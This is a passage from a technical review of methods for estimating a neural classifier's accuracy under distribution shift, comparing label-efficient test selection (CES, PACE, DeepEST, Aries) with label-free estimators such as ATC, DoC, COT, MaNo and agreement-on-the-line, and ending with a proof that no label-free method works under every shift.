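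| AndroZoo + 2019 apps | 96.4% | 1.67 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 2.29 | 14.62 |

The Dave row provides little evidence about shift because the model's "accuracy" was 98.4% both before and after the new images were added. Accuracy here means one minus the root-mean-square error of the steering angle.

Averaged over the four classification rows, the error is 2.1 points for PACE, 2.3 for both CES and random choice, 2.8 for GD and 3.1 for STD. So the results on natural shifts don't support the advice Zhang and colleagues draw from their full results, which is to choose diverse examples when estimating accuracy. CES and PACE do better here than in the overall table because their largest errors were on adversarial, corrupted and resampled data.

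### How much of the ranking is luck?

The binomial formula gives the expected error of random choice. Averaged over budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, this error is about 7.9 × √(p(1 − p)) points, where *p* is the model's accuracy. For the Drebin setting, where accuracy is 84.5%, the formula gives 2.8 points, and Zhang and colleagues measured 2.5. For the customer reviews, it gives 3.2 points, and they measured 3.06.

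Gaps of this size could be due to chance. Each setting has 12 random samples, from three runs at each of four budgets, and the average miss over 12 samples has a standard error of nearly a quarter of its value. With different random samples, the Drebin figure could easily have been 2.2 or 3.4.

Over all 22 classification settings, the formula predicts an average miss of about 2.2 points for random choice, almost exactly what GD and STD scored. The measured 1.97 is slightly lower by chance. The study is therefore not good evidence that random choice is more or less accurate than the two diversity methods. The same caution applies to apparent wins by purpose-built methods. PACE's 1.14 on the customer reviews looks far better than 3.06, but with 12 samples a difference has to reach about 60% to stand out from the noise, and this one barely does. Among dozens of such comparisons, a few will look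 that good by chance.

(Some of the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list for their models do not fit their own results. They give 42.9% for the adversarial film reviews, yet random samples there contained 39 mistakes in every 125 reviews, which implies about 69%. For the adversarial apps they list 57.3%, and the samples imply about 91%. For Drebin, the results point to roughly 87% rather than 84.5%, which would lower the expected miss from 2.8 to 2.6 points. Using the implied accuracies leaves the overall prediction at 2.2.)

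Larger budgets help to separate bad luck from bias. If a method is merely noisy, its error shrinks as the labels increase. If it favours easy or hard examples, much of the error stays. In an extra test on unshifted film reviews, Zhang and colleagues raised the budget to between 500 and 1,000 labels, on average six times as many as before:

| Method | 50–200 labels | 500–1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
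| Random choice | 4.12 | 1.29 |
| GD | 4.33 | 0.44 |
| CES | 1.75 | 1.26 |
| PACE | 3.38 | 3.23 |
| DeepEST | 24.17 | 22.28 |

PACE's error hardly changed, so most of it must be bias. GD's 0.44 is the study's best evidence that choosing diverse examples can beat random choice, for which the formula predicts about 1.0 at these budgets. But that result comes from one model on one dataset with no shift.

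Zhang and colleagues also report that the ranking of methods barely changes from one type of shift to another. This holds overall, largely because the gaps at the bottom of the ranking are so large. A method that seeks out errors will give a very inaccurate raw estimate on foggy digits, new apps and skewed reviews. The order does change among the leading methods. CES had the lowest error under label shift, 1.06 points against 1.59 for random choice, but that average covers only three settings and the difference is again small enough to be due to chance.

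### DeepEST without its weights

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that they didn't apply DeepEST's weights. If so, the average error of 22.68 points they found for DeepEST is not a fair measure of the method, though an error that large would otherwise rule it out for practical use.

LeNet-5, a small network, is 98.7% accurate on the ordinary digits, so its true error rate is 1.3%. DeepEST's selections contained an average of 34.75 mistakes per 125 labels, an error rate of 27.8%. An unweighted accuracy estimate from those labels would be 26.5 points too low, and the study reports an estimation error of 26.35. On the half-adversarial digits, the same calculation gives 35.7 points and the study reports 36.4. The figures match only approximately because the count of mistakes is an average over four budgets. On the Dave road images, where DeepEST selected exactly as many mistakes as random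 choice did, its estimation error was only 2.06.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepEST does badly because it selects too many inputs that the model gets wrong, so its sample isn't representative. But DeepEST's weights correct for this, so the figure of 22.68 points was almost certainly calculated from the raw sample, without those weights.

In the original paper, Guerriero and colleagues applied the weights when they tested five image classifiers on unshifted data, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. One classifier was a CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% accuracy. When DeepEST was guided by confidence, an average of 85 of the 200 images it selected were misclassified, so the unweighted sample would have given an accuracy of 57.5%, 36 points too low. The weights removed most of this error, leaving a typical miss that works out at four or five points, but the mean squared error was still about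 seven times that of random choice.

DeepEST did better with its combined score of confidence and distance. On three of the five classifiers, its mean squared error was between a third and a seventeenth of random choice's. On the other two, it was 1.5 and 2 times as large. Two equally good methods can easily differ by a factor of two over 30 repetitions, so the two losses may be due to chance. The differences on the other three classifiers are larger than that and are probably real.

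*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a follow-up study, found less favourable results. It compared eight sampling methods, each with the estimator it requires, on nine image classifiers with accuracies from 57% to 95%. DeepEST was significantly worse than random choice in most comparisons, and so was a new method that first picks a group of images and then an image within it. Most of the rest performed about as well as random choice. This study ran DeepEST with confidence or distance alone and left out the combined score, which may explain why DeepEST did not repeat its earlier success.

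The new two-stage method's median error was often similar to that of the other methods, but a few of its estimates were very far off. Guerriero and colleagues traced these to mistakes the model made with high confidence, which carry large weights. A shift that produces more such mistakes would make the problem worse.

The weighted methods did find more of the model's mistakes for the same number of labels. One method from *DeepSample* sorts the images into ten groups by confidence, draws at random within each group and weights the groups by size. Its accuracy estimates were about as close as those of random choice on all three image collections. Yet among 200 labelled images, it found 38 mistakes on MNIST, compared with 15 for random choice, and 109 on CIFAR-100, compared with 78. This would help a developer who wants to fix the model as well as measure its accuracy, at least on familiar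 data.

None of these tests involved a shift. Guerriero and colleagues cite the finding by Recht's group that accuracy falls on newly collected images, and in response they split each dataset afresh and retrained the models. The models had therefore never seen the test images, but those images still came from the same collection as the training images.

### Choosing the right layer

CES and PACE also depend on which hidden layer supplies their features, even without distribution shift. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on ten classifiers, two for each of five image datasets, using each of the last three hidden layers in turn. At 14 budgets from 50 to 180 labels, they recorded whether CES, PACE or random choice came closest to the true accuracy.

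| Layer used | CES closest | PACE closest | Random closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 49% | 3% | 49% |
| Second-last | 44% | 19% | 38% |
| Third-last | 34% | 26% | 39% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that only CES with the second-last layer beats random choice, but its lead is small. In 140 comparisons, covering ten classifiers at 14 budgets each, CES won about 61 and random choice about 53. These comparisons are not independent, because they share models and images. The count of wins also doesn't show how much closer the winning estimates were.

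Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On one network for house-number photographs, CES with the last layer came closest at 71% of budgets. On a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, random choice was best at 71% to 86% of budgets, whichever layer the other two methods used. The best layer for CES also changed with the budget, from the second-last with 50 labels to the last with 180. The same group saw no consistent advantage for CES or PACE on corrupted images when they tested *Aries*.

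Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about layers in *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the journal version of this work. Their results make it hard to trust the original claim that CES needs only about half as many labels as random sampling. Guerriero and colleagues' figures also cast doubt on that claim. In their 2021 tests, the precision of CES was between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of random choice on four of the five classifiers, and 2.5 times on the other. For the least accurate of the five, CES's estimates drifted away from the true accuracy as the number of labels grew from 200 to 800. In their 2024 tests, CES again failed to improve steadily on CIFAR-100. An error that persists as labels are added suggests bias, as with PACE on the film reviews.

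### Images made to mislead

Most of the study by Hu and colleagues concerns methods for finding errors, and its most striking numbers don't directly measure how well accuracy can be estimated. They used a search algorithm to alter the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of images until they had two kinds of misleading example. The model classified the first kind correctly but with great uncertainty. On most datasets, it gave its top class a probability of no more than 50% and the runner-up almost as much. It classified the second kind wrongly with high confidence, usually above 95%.

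They then added one kind at a time to the ordinary test set, adding as many images as the labelling budget allowed them to label, a tenth of the original set. They scored each method by the number of mistakes it found, as a share of the most it could have found with that budget. When they added the uncertain but correct images, DeepGini fell from 69% to 14% because it used most of its labels on them. Picking the images with the lowest confidence fell from 70% to 9%, below random choice, which stayed at about 13%. When Hu and colleagues added confident mistakes instead, both methods missed nearly all of them. Random choice found 9%, the same as the share of the enlarged test set that it labelled.

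These images cause much less trouble when the goal is to estimate accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 9,000 of 10,000 images. Adding 1,000 uncertain but correct images raises its accuracy to 90.9%, and adding 1,000 confident mistakes lowers it to 81.8%. A random sample reflects either change because it includes the new images in proportion to their number. It contains few of the mistakes, but enough to estimate how common they are.

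A weighted method is also right on average in both cases, though its estimates can become noisier, especially in the case with confident mistakes. So a result about error-finding can be a sign that a weighted estimator will be noisier, but the drop from 69% to 14% can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

### The missing test

The natural-shift evidence for these methods consists of six settings from Zhang and colleagues: the five in the table and the 2018 apps, where random choice was again off by 1.67 points. The models are small. LeNet-5 has about 90,000 parameters, and the film-review network has about 650,000.

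Half of each target set is also familiar data. If the original half of the EMNIST set was as easy as before, LeNet-5 was right on about 87% of the new digits, and the film-review model was right on about 70% of the customer reviews. Accuracy would therefore often be lower on a target set of only new data, and random sampling would have a larger error. The selection methods might do better or worse on such a set, because some of them can exploit the obvious structure of a mixture of two collections. One method that Zhang and colleagues tested sorts inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, then picks uncertain examples from the familiar group and random ones from the other. It was off by 0.92 points on the EMNIST mixture, but by 12.46 on the Drebin one.

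No published study appears to have run CES, PACE, DeepEST or active testing on the WILDS datasets or on ImageNet's natural test sets. For active testing, the closest evidence is the missing-sevens experiment by Kossen's group, which used an artificial shift. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models with a surrogate that learns from examples in its prompt, which takes less compute than the repeated retraining earlier surrogates needed. It also addresses the problem, shared by every method here, that a user normally runs the selection once and has no true accuracy to check the estimate against.

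The missing comparison would be easy to run because the WILDS test sets already have labels. Researchers could hide the labels, use each method to choose 100 examples, compare the resulting estimate with the true accuracy, and repeat this as often as they liked. For methods with a random element, about 450 repetitions on a given target set would be enough to distinguish a 10% difference in average error from random variation.

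## How can accuracy be estimated without any new labels?

Every label-free method computes a quantity from the model's outputs on the target set, such as the average confidence, and assumes that the relation between this quantity and accuracy stays the same under the shift. The methods compute different quantities, so they fail under different shifts. If a method gives only a score, a developer also has to convert it into an accuracy by fitting a line to datasets where the accuracy is known.

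### Confidence

A classifier's last layer gives each class a number, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities by computing exp(fⱼ)/Σ exp(fₖ) for each class *j*, and the largest probability is the model's confidence. The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the average confidence (AC) over the target set. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on that set, meaning that, for example, 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct.

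Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, chosen on the source validation data to make confidence match accuracy. The same number may not do this on the target set, and checking requires target labels.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the difference of confidences (DoC) between source and target:

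estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (AC on source − AC on target).

This removes the effect of overconfidence if the model is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets. Temperature scaling brings AC on the source data close to the source accuracy, so DoC and AC give nearly the same estimate after scaling. When a target set contains only some of the source classes, as ImageNet-R does, Guillory and colleagues use the highest probability among the shared classes and compute the source figures only on images from those classes.

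*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts images instead of averaging their confidence. It sets a threshold *t* so that the share of source validation images with confidence below *t* equals the model's error rate on those images. The estimated accuracy is then the share of target images with confidence above *t*.

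Suppose a model is right on eight of ten source images, and these are its confidences on them and on ten target images:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.862 |
| Target | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.770 |

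AC gives 77%. Confidence has dropped by 9.2 points, so DoC gives 80 − 9.2 = 70.8%. For ATC, two source images have to fall below the threshold, which puts it between 0.70 and 0.80. At 0.75, six target images lie above it, and the estimate is 60%. (At 0.79 only five would, and the estimate would be 50%. With thousands of validation images the threshold has much less room to move.)

ATC's estimate is correct when the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of right predictions below it, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right predictions from wrong ones. In the example, the two mistakes on the source data could be the images with confidences of 0.95 and 0.55, and the threshold would be the same. The two numbers are equal on the source data by construction, and ATC assumes that they stay equal on the target set. If a shift adds wrong predictions above the threshold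 without adding as many right predictions below it, the estimate is too high.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple setting where each input has two features. The first predicts the class perfectly, while the second is only correlated with it, as grassy backgrounds are with cows. The model relies on both. If the second feature becomes less predictive in the target data, accuracy falls, and ATC estimates the new accuracy exactly, whereas AC and DoC do not. But if the first feature also covers a narrower range in the target data, so that more inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, ATC's estimate can be too high.

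ATC can also use negative entropy, Σpⱼ log pⱼ, in place of confidence, which takes all the class probabilities into account. For example, a prediction split 60/40 between two classes has the same confidence as one that gives 60% to one class and 10% to each of four others. Their negative entropies are −0.67 and −1.23, so the first prediction counts as more certain.

### The expected mix of classes

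When a model does badly on new data, it often predicts some classes far too frequently. Average confidence does not account for this. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) presents confidence optimal transport (COT), which treats this overprediction as a sign of low accuracy.

COT assigns a label to every target image so that the labels occur in the same proportions as in the source data. The penalty for assigning class *j* to an image is 1 − pⱼ, where pⱼ is the model's probability for that class. COT finds the assignment with the lowest total penalty, and the average penalty per image is the estimated error rate.

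For example, suppose that half of the source images show frogs and half show deer. A model gives four target images frog probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so it predicts "frog" every time, with an average confidence of 80%. COT has to label two of the images "deer", and it picks the last two because they have the lowest frog probabilities. It then subtracts the model's probability for each assigned label from 1, which gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6. These average 0.4, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. If two of the images do show deer, the true accuracy is 50%.

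Without the constraint, each image would get the model's own prediction as its label, and the estimate would equal average confidence (AC). COT therefore never estimates a higher accuracy than AC. A variant, COTT, adds a threshold, as ATC does. It sets the threshold so that the share of source images with a higher cost equals the model's source error rate, then reports the share of target images above the threshold as the estimated target error rate. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would give an estimated accuracy of 50%.

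Both methods assume that each class makes up the same share of the source data and the target set. If so, COT's estimated error is guaranteed to be at least half the gap between the predicted and true class shares, however badly calibrated the model is. In the example, the model predicts "frog" for 100% of the images, but only 50% are frogs, so COT's estimated error is at least 25%.

Under label shift, the constraint makes the estimate less accurate. If all four images show frogs, the model is 100% accurate, but COT still estimates 60%. Lu and colleagues found that COTT overestimated the error on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments whose class shares differ between source and target. Both methods therefore suit Camelyon17, which has balanced classes, better than camera-trap data where the new locations have different animals.

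### The shape of the outputs

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) sorts label-free scores by whether they use confidence, dispersity or both. Dispersity is how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) found that dispersity is informative by itself. For each of four ImageNet models, dispersity had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across the corrupted sets of ImageNet-C.

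To combine the two signals, Deng and colleagues put the model's probabilities in a matrix with one row for each of the *N* target images and one column for each of the *K* classes. Their score is the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, divided by its largest possible value, √(min(N, K) × N). Singular values measure how far a matrix stretches along each of its independent directions. If the model puts nearly every image in the same class, the rows point in nearly the same direction, and only one singular value is large. If its probabilities are spread across classes, the rows are short, and all the singular values shrink.

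The score relies on an accurate model's predictions being spread evenly across classes, so the target set must be reasonably balanced. If a model is certain and correct on nine frogs and one deer, the singular values are 3 and 1, so the score is 4/√20 = 0.89, although the accuracy is 100%. Deng and colleagues report that the nuclear norm tolerates moderate imbalance but needs changes when it is severe.

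MaNo, from Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, is easier to compute. It converts the logits into shares qᵢₖ that add up to 1 for each image, then computes

((1/NK) Σ qᵢₖ⁴)^(1/4),

where the sum runs over all images and classes. The fourth power gives most of the weight to large shares, so the score is high when the model is confident. The underlying assumption is that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few images. An image's distance from the boundary, which the size of its logits reflects, is then a sign of whether the model classifies it correctly. If a shift moves many images close to a boundary, or moves whole groups of images deep into the wrong side, distance tells much less.

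The exponential in the softmax function magnifies errors in the logits, and MaNo is meant to limit this. If the model seems uncertain about the target set overall, MaNo replaces exp(f) with 1 + f + f²/2 for each logit f. For logits of 6 and 2, the exponentials differ by a factor of 55, while the polynomial values, 25 and 5, differ by a factor of 5. The published rule uses the polynomial when the average of −log p over all images and classes is at most 5, where p is the softmax probability. That average is always at least the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which exceeds 5 for 149 or more classes. By this formula, an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes would always keep the exponential.

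An example with four images and two classes shows which methods detect predictions skewed toward one class. It uses equally common source classes for COT and softmax probabilities as the shares for MaNo.

| Model's predictions | AC | COT | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, two images in each class | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 100% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
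| 50/50 on every image | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AC and MaNo give the first two rows the same score. COT and the nuclear norm distinguish them, but would also penalize a model that correctly puts all four images in one class. The last column shows why a score needs to be converted into an accuracy estimate. The value 0.84 is the highest MaNo can reach with two classes, not an accuracy of 84%.

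The dispersion score uses the features from the last hidden layer. It groups the target images by predicted class and finds the mean feature vector μⱼ of each group and the mean μ of the whole set. With nⱼ images in group *j*, the score is

log(Σ nⱼ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (K − 1)).

A high score means that the groups lie far apart. Using the score to estimate accuracy assumes that a network that separates the classes clearly also identifies them correctly. However, a tight, distant group of images with the wrong label also raises the score.

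The energy method of Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, works on the logits before the softmax function. Each image has an energy

Z = −T log Σ exp(fⱼ/T),

where *T* is a fixed temperature. Large logits give a low energy, and images that the model classifies correctly tend to have lower energies than its mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that average energy rose as they added more fog to CIFAR-10 images and accuracy fell. Their final score, called meta-distribution energy (MDE), applies a softmax across the images of the target set:

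MDE = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(exp(Zᵢ) / Σₘ exp(Zₘ)).

After this step, adding the same amount to every energy leaves MDE unchanged, because the amount cancels in the fraction. For example, two images with energies of −10 and −6 have an MDE of 2.02, and so do two images with energies of −5 and −1. MDE therefore depends on how widely the energies vary within the target set, and it cannot detect a shift that raises them all equally. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of images, so it can only be compared between sets of the same size.

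*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score based on gradients, which indicate how training would change the network. The method treats the model's confident predictions as correct labels, gives the remaining images random labels, and computes the gradient of the loss for the last layer. A large gradient suggests that the model fits the target set poorly. Because the method treats every confident mistake as a correct answer, it assumes that most mistakes have low confidence.

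### From a score to an accuracy

AC, ATC, COT, COTT and the simple form of DoC estimate accuracy directly. The nuclear norm, MaNo, the dispersion score, MDE and the gradient score produce values that must be converted to accuracy using several datasets on which the model's accuracy is known. Researchers usually make these datasets by editing labelled source images, since the target set has no labels.

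AutoEval, a method by Deng and Zheng from 2021, is built entirely around this idea. It applies random image transformations to the source test set and produces many altered copies, whose labels are still known. For each copy, it measures accuracy and the Fréchet distance to the original in the network's feature space,

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean features of the two sets, C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same means and covariances. A regression then learns how accuracy falls as the distance grows. For a new target set, the developer computes the distance and reads off the accuracy.

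The regression works only if a natural shift lowers accuracy as much as an edit of the same distance. But a new camera with a strong colour tint might move the features a long way without making the animals harder to recognise, while a change of species might move them less and cause many more errors. Guillory and colleagues tested this by fitting regressions on one group of corruptions. Fréchet distance and most other distance measures predicted accuracy better than average confidence did on other corruptions, but they all did worse than average confidence on natural shifts.

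DoC can also serve as a score in such a regression, where it was the best of the measures tested on natural shifts. Its advantage over average confidence shrank for networks whose training had included artificially altered images, and disappeared for one of them. A corruption that a network has learned to handle reduces its accuracy less than an unfamiliar change of the same size, so a line fitted to corruptions can give inaccurate estimates on natural shifts.

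Garg and colleagues found that the line can change even between related datasets. They fitted DoC to shifted images of familiar subgroups, such as the breeds of dog in the training data, and applied the result to new subgroups. On one dataset, the fit nearly halved DoC's error, but ATC's estimates were still closer without any fitting. Xie and colleagues fitted lines on ImageNet-C and tested them on ImageNet-V2 images with ten new kinds of corruption. MaNo's results stayed close to its line, while AC and the dispersion score followed different trends on the two datasets. Both datasets consisted of edited images, so the test doesn't show that MaNo's line would hold for unedited photographs.

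### Several models

If two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong. The simplest method based on disagreement trains the same network twice with different random seeds and uses the share of target images on which the two disagree as the estimated error rate. Disagreement on 15% of the images gives an estimated accuracy of 85%. The estimate is too optimistic if the networks make the same mistakes, which is likely when they have learned from the same data.

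Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming that it equals accuracy. Earlier research had shown that, for many shifts, the source and target accuracies of a large collection of models lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation. This applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to each accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

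Fitting *a* and *b* this way requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks often lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. A developer can therefore fit *a* and *b* to the agreement rates and apply them to a model's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy.

On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 95% source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. The line maps this to 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, and Φ(1.205) gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9% for the same model.

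This method, called ALine-S, uses the target agreements only to fit the line. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others. For models *i* and *j*, it assumes that the average of their two transformed target accuracies equals

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × (average of the two transformed source accuracies − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)).

Each pair of models provides one equation, and the unknowns are the models' target accuracies. Two models give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three. Baek and colleagues also got good estimates when the models were versions of a single network saved at different points in its training, though these were slightly worse than the estimates from separately trained models.

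An unusual advantage of this approach is that developers can tell without labels when its estimate is unreliable. When the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the accuracies don't either. On Camelyon17, for example, the R-squared was 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy.

However, a good linear fit between agreement rates does not guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, another recreation of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement rates lay almost perfectly on a line, with an R-squared of 0.996, but this line differed slightly from the accuracy line. For a model with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Checking the fit would not have revealed this four-point gap. Researchers have observed the match between the two lines in neural networks but have not fully explained it. It failed for other kinds of model, such as random forests,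 whose agreement rates formed a line with a different slope.

### Stability and Aries

A prediction is more likely to be right if it stays the same when the image is altered slightly. Neighbourhood invariance alters each target image several times, for example by cropping or rotating it slightly, and finds the largest share of the altered versions that the model puts in one class. If the model calls eight of ten versions "frog", the image scores 0.8. The average score over the target set must then be fitted to accuracy. The method assumes that the alterations preserve the true class and that stability has the same relation to accuracy after a shift. Images of one species that the model consistently mistakes for another would still score 1.

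Aries, the method by Hu and colleagues that groups images by stability, disturbs the network instead of the image. It works on networks with dropout layers, where neurons are switched off at random, normally only during training. Aries keeps dropout on and runs each image through the network 50 times, each time with a random half of the neurons in those layers switched off. The image's stability is the share of the 50 predictions that match the most common one. Hu and colleagues use it as a proxy for the image's distance from the nearest decision boundary.

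The method then averages two estimates. For the bucket estimate, it sorts the labelled source images into buckets by stability and measures the accuracy in each. It sorts the target images the same way and assumes that accuracy within each bucket is unchanged. For the confident-share estimate, it multiplies source accuracy by the ratio of the target share to the source share of images in the top bucket, where the votes are unanimous.

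Here is an example with three buckets:

| Bucket | Source images | Source accuracy | Target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least stable | 200 | 60% | 300 |
| Middle | 300 | 70% | 400 |
| Most stable | 400 | 80% | 500 |

The bucket estimate is (300 × 60% + 400 × 70% + 500 × 80%)/1,200 = 71.7%. For the other estimate, source accuracy over all 900 images is 72.2%. The top bucket's share has fallen from 400/900 to 500/1,200, or from 44.4% to 41.7%, so the confident-share estimate is 72.2% × 41.7/44.4 = 67.7%. The average is 69.7%. (Hu and colleagues' own example has the same buckets but weights them by their source sizes and takes source accuracy to be 70%, which departs from their algorithm.)

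The bucket estimate assumes, much as ATC does, that a given level of stability indicates the same accuracy on source and target data. The confident-share estimate is harder to justify. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy rises linearly with the share of unanimous images, but their formula also assumes that accuracy is zero when no images are unanimous.

This makes the confident-share estimate too low whenever the bucket estimate is right and the unanimous share has fallen. Suppose a model is right on 90% of unanimous images and 50% of the rest, and the unanimous share falls from 80% to 60%. If those accuracies hold, overall accuracy falls from 82% to 74%, as the bucket estimate predicts. The confident-share estimate is 82% × 60/80 = 61.5%, so the average of the two is about six points too low. The average is correct only if accuracy within the buckets has also fallen, by just enough to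 lower overall accuracy by those six points.

Hu and colleagues tested two networks on CIFAR-10-C and two on Tiny-ImageNet-C, each with 13 types of image corruption. The bucket estimate was too high in 48 of the 52 cases, and the confident-share estimate was too low in 48. The errors in the final estimates ranged from 0.03 to 2.60 points and averaged less than one point for each network.

On Tiny-ImageNet-C, the mean of the two estimates was accurate because their large errors cancelled. For a ResNet101, the bucket estimate was off by 7.1 points on average and the confident-share estimate by 7.2, but their mean was off by 0.3 points. With altered contrast, the two estimates were about 60.9% and 39.4%. Their mean was 50.1%, close to the true accuracy of 50.2%. There is no theoretical reason for the errors to be equal in size, so they could easily fail to cancel under another kind of shift.

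The balance also depends on the settings. These are average errors in points for three of the networks, with different shares of neurons switched off:

| Network | 10% off | 40% off | 50% off | 60% off | 90% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10-C) | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| ResNet101 (Tiny-ImageNet-C) | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

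Hu and colleagues recommend turning off 50% of neurons because it did best overall, but they needed labels to find that out. They also needed labels to choose the number of buckets, and using 10 instead of 50 raised the average error from 0.6 to 2.6 points. For VGG16, the result at the recommended setting looks odd. On images with zoom blur, the error climbs steadily from 0.6 points with 10% of neurons off to 4.0 with 40% off, drops to 0.8 at 50%, then jumps to 8.0 at 60%. Randomly changing the network's weights instead of using dropout gave average errors of 7 and 11 points for the two Tiny-ImageNet networks.

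Aries beat the other label-free methods in 50 of the 52 cases, but those methods were weak. One was AutoEval. The version that used a neural network for regression had an average error of 147 points for VGG16, so its accuracy estimates were far outside the range from 0% to 100%. The other method counted predictions above a fixed confidence of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The ResNet101's predictions rarely reached that confidence, so this method underestimated its accuracy by more than 50 points. ATC would probably have avoided most of that error because it chooses its threshold to match the source data, but Hu and colleagues did not include ATC or DoC.

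Aries gave the closest accuracy estimate in 96 of 128 comparisons with CES, PACE and random selection, which used 50 to 180 labels. This is roughly what one would expect, since at 87% accuracy the estimate from a random sample of that size is off by two to four points on average. The error of CES also varied with the number of labels, ranging from 0.01 to 2.44 points for ResNet20 on brightened images. If Aries kept its error below one point on new data, it would clearly be the better choice, because it needs no labels.

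The tests give little reason to expect that. The CIFAR-10 corruptions were mild, lowering average accuracy from 87.4% to 82.5% for ResNet20 and from 91.4% to 89.2% for VGG16. Assuming that VGG16 had kept its source accuracy would have given an error of only 2.4 points. Accuracy fell much more on Tiny-ImageNet-C, by 17 and 21 points, but the ResNet101 estimates there relied on cancellation. Hu and colleagues did not test any natural shift, explaining that it is difficult to collect and label new data on a large scale. However, labelled sets such as CIFAR-10.1 were already available.

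## Why can no label-free method be right under every shift?

Two target sets can contain the same images and still have different labels. A label-free method gives the same estimate for both, so if the model's accuracy differs between them, at least one estimate is wrong. A better method cannot fix this, because the missing information is in the labels. Without labels, users have to rely on assumptions about the shift, and those assumptions may be wrong.

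### The same images with different labels

Suppose a target set holds 100 camera-trap photographs. In 30 of them, the animal that set off the camera has already left, and the model predicts "empty". It gets 60 of the other 70 right. The model is then right on 90 of the 100 if ecologists label each photograph separately, but on 60 if they label every photograph in a burst with the animal that triggered it.

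A label-free method receives the same pixels, confidences, hidden-layer outputs and source data in both cases, so it returns the same estimate, *e*. The true accuracies are 90% and 60%, so its errors are |*e* − 90| and |*e* − 60| points. These add up to at least 30, so at least one must be 15 or more. An estimate of 75% is off by 15 points in both cases, while an estimate of 88% is off by 2 points in one case and 28 in the other. Randomizing the method doesn't help, because its average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 30.

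More unlabelled photographs don't help either, but a few labels do. In a random sample of 20, the model would be right on about 18 if ecologists label each photograph separately and about 12 if they label by burst.

If the labels can change in any way, the photographs are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. The safest guess is then 50%, which can be off by 50 points.

### The proof

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume unlimited data, so the user knows the full source distribution and the target distribution of inputs, P(x). A quantity is *identifiable* if only one value is compatible with this knowledge. They show that, without assumptions about the classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the target's P(y|x) is.

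If only one P(y|x) is possible, the user can compute the probability that the model is right on each input, then average these probabilities over the target set to estimate the model's accuracy.

For the other direction, suppose that two versions, p and p′, are both possible, and that the classes are "frog" and "deer". A classifier could predict "deer" wherever p gives "frog" a higher probability than p′ does, and "frog" wherever p gives "frog" a lower one. On every input where p and p′ differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p than under p′. Its error rates under p and p′ differ by the average of |p − p′| over the target inputs, so its accuracy is not identifiable.

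For example, suppose half of the target images are close-ups and half are distant shots:

| | Frogs among close-ups | Frogs among distant shots | Error of the proof's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under p | 90% | 20% | 85% |
| Under p′ | 60% | 40% | 60% |

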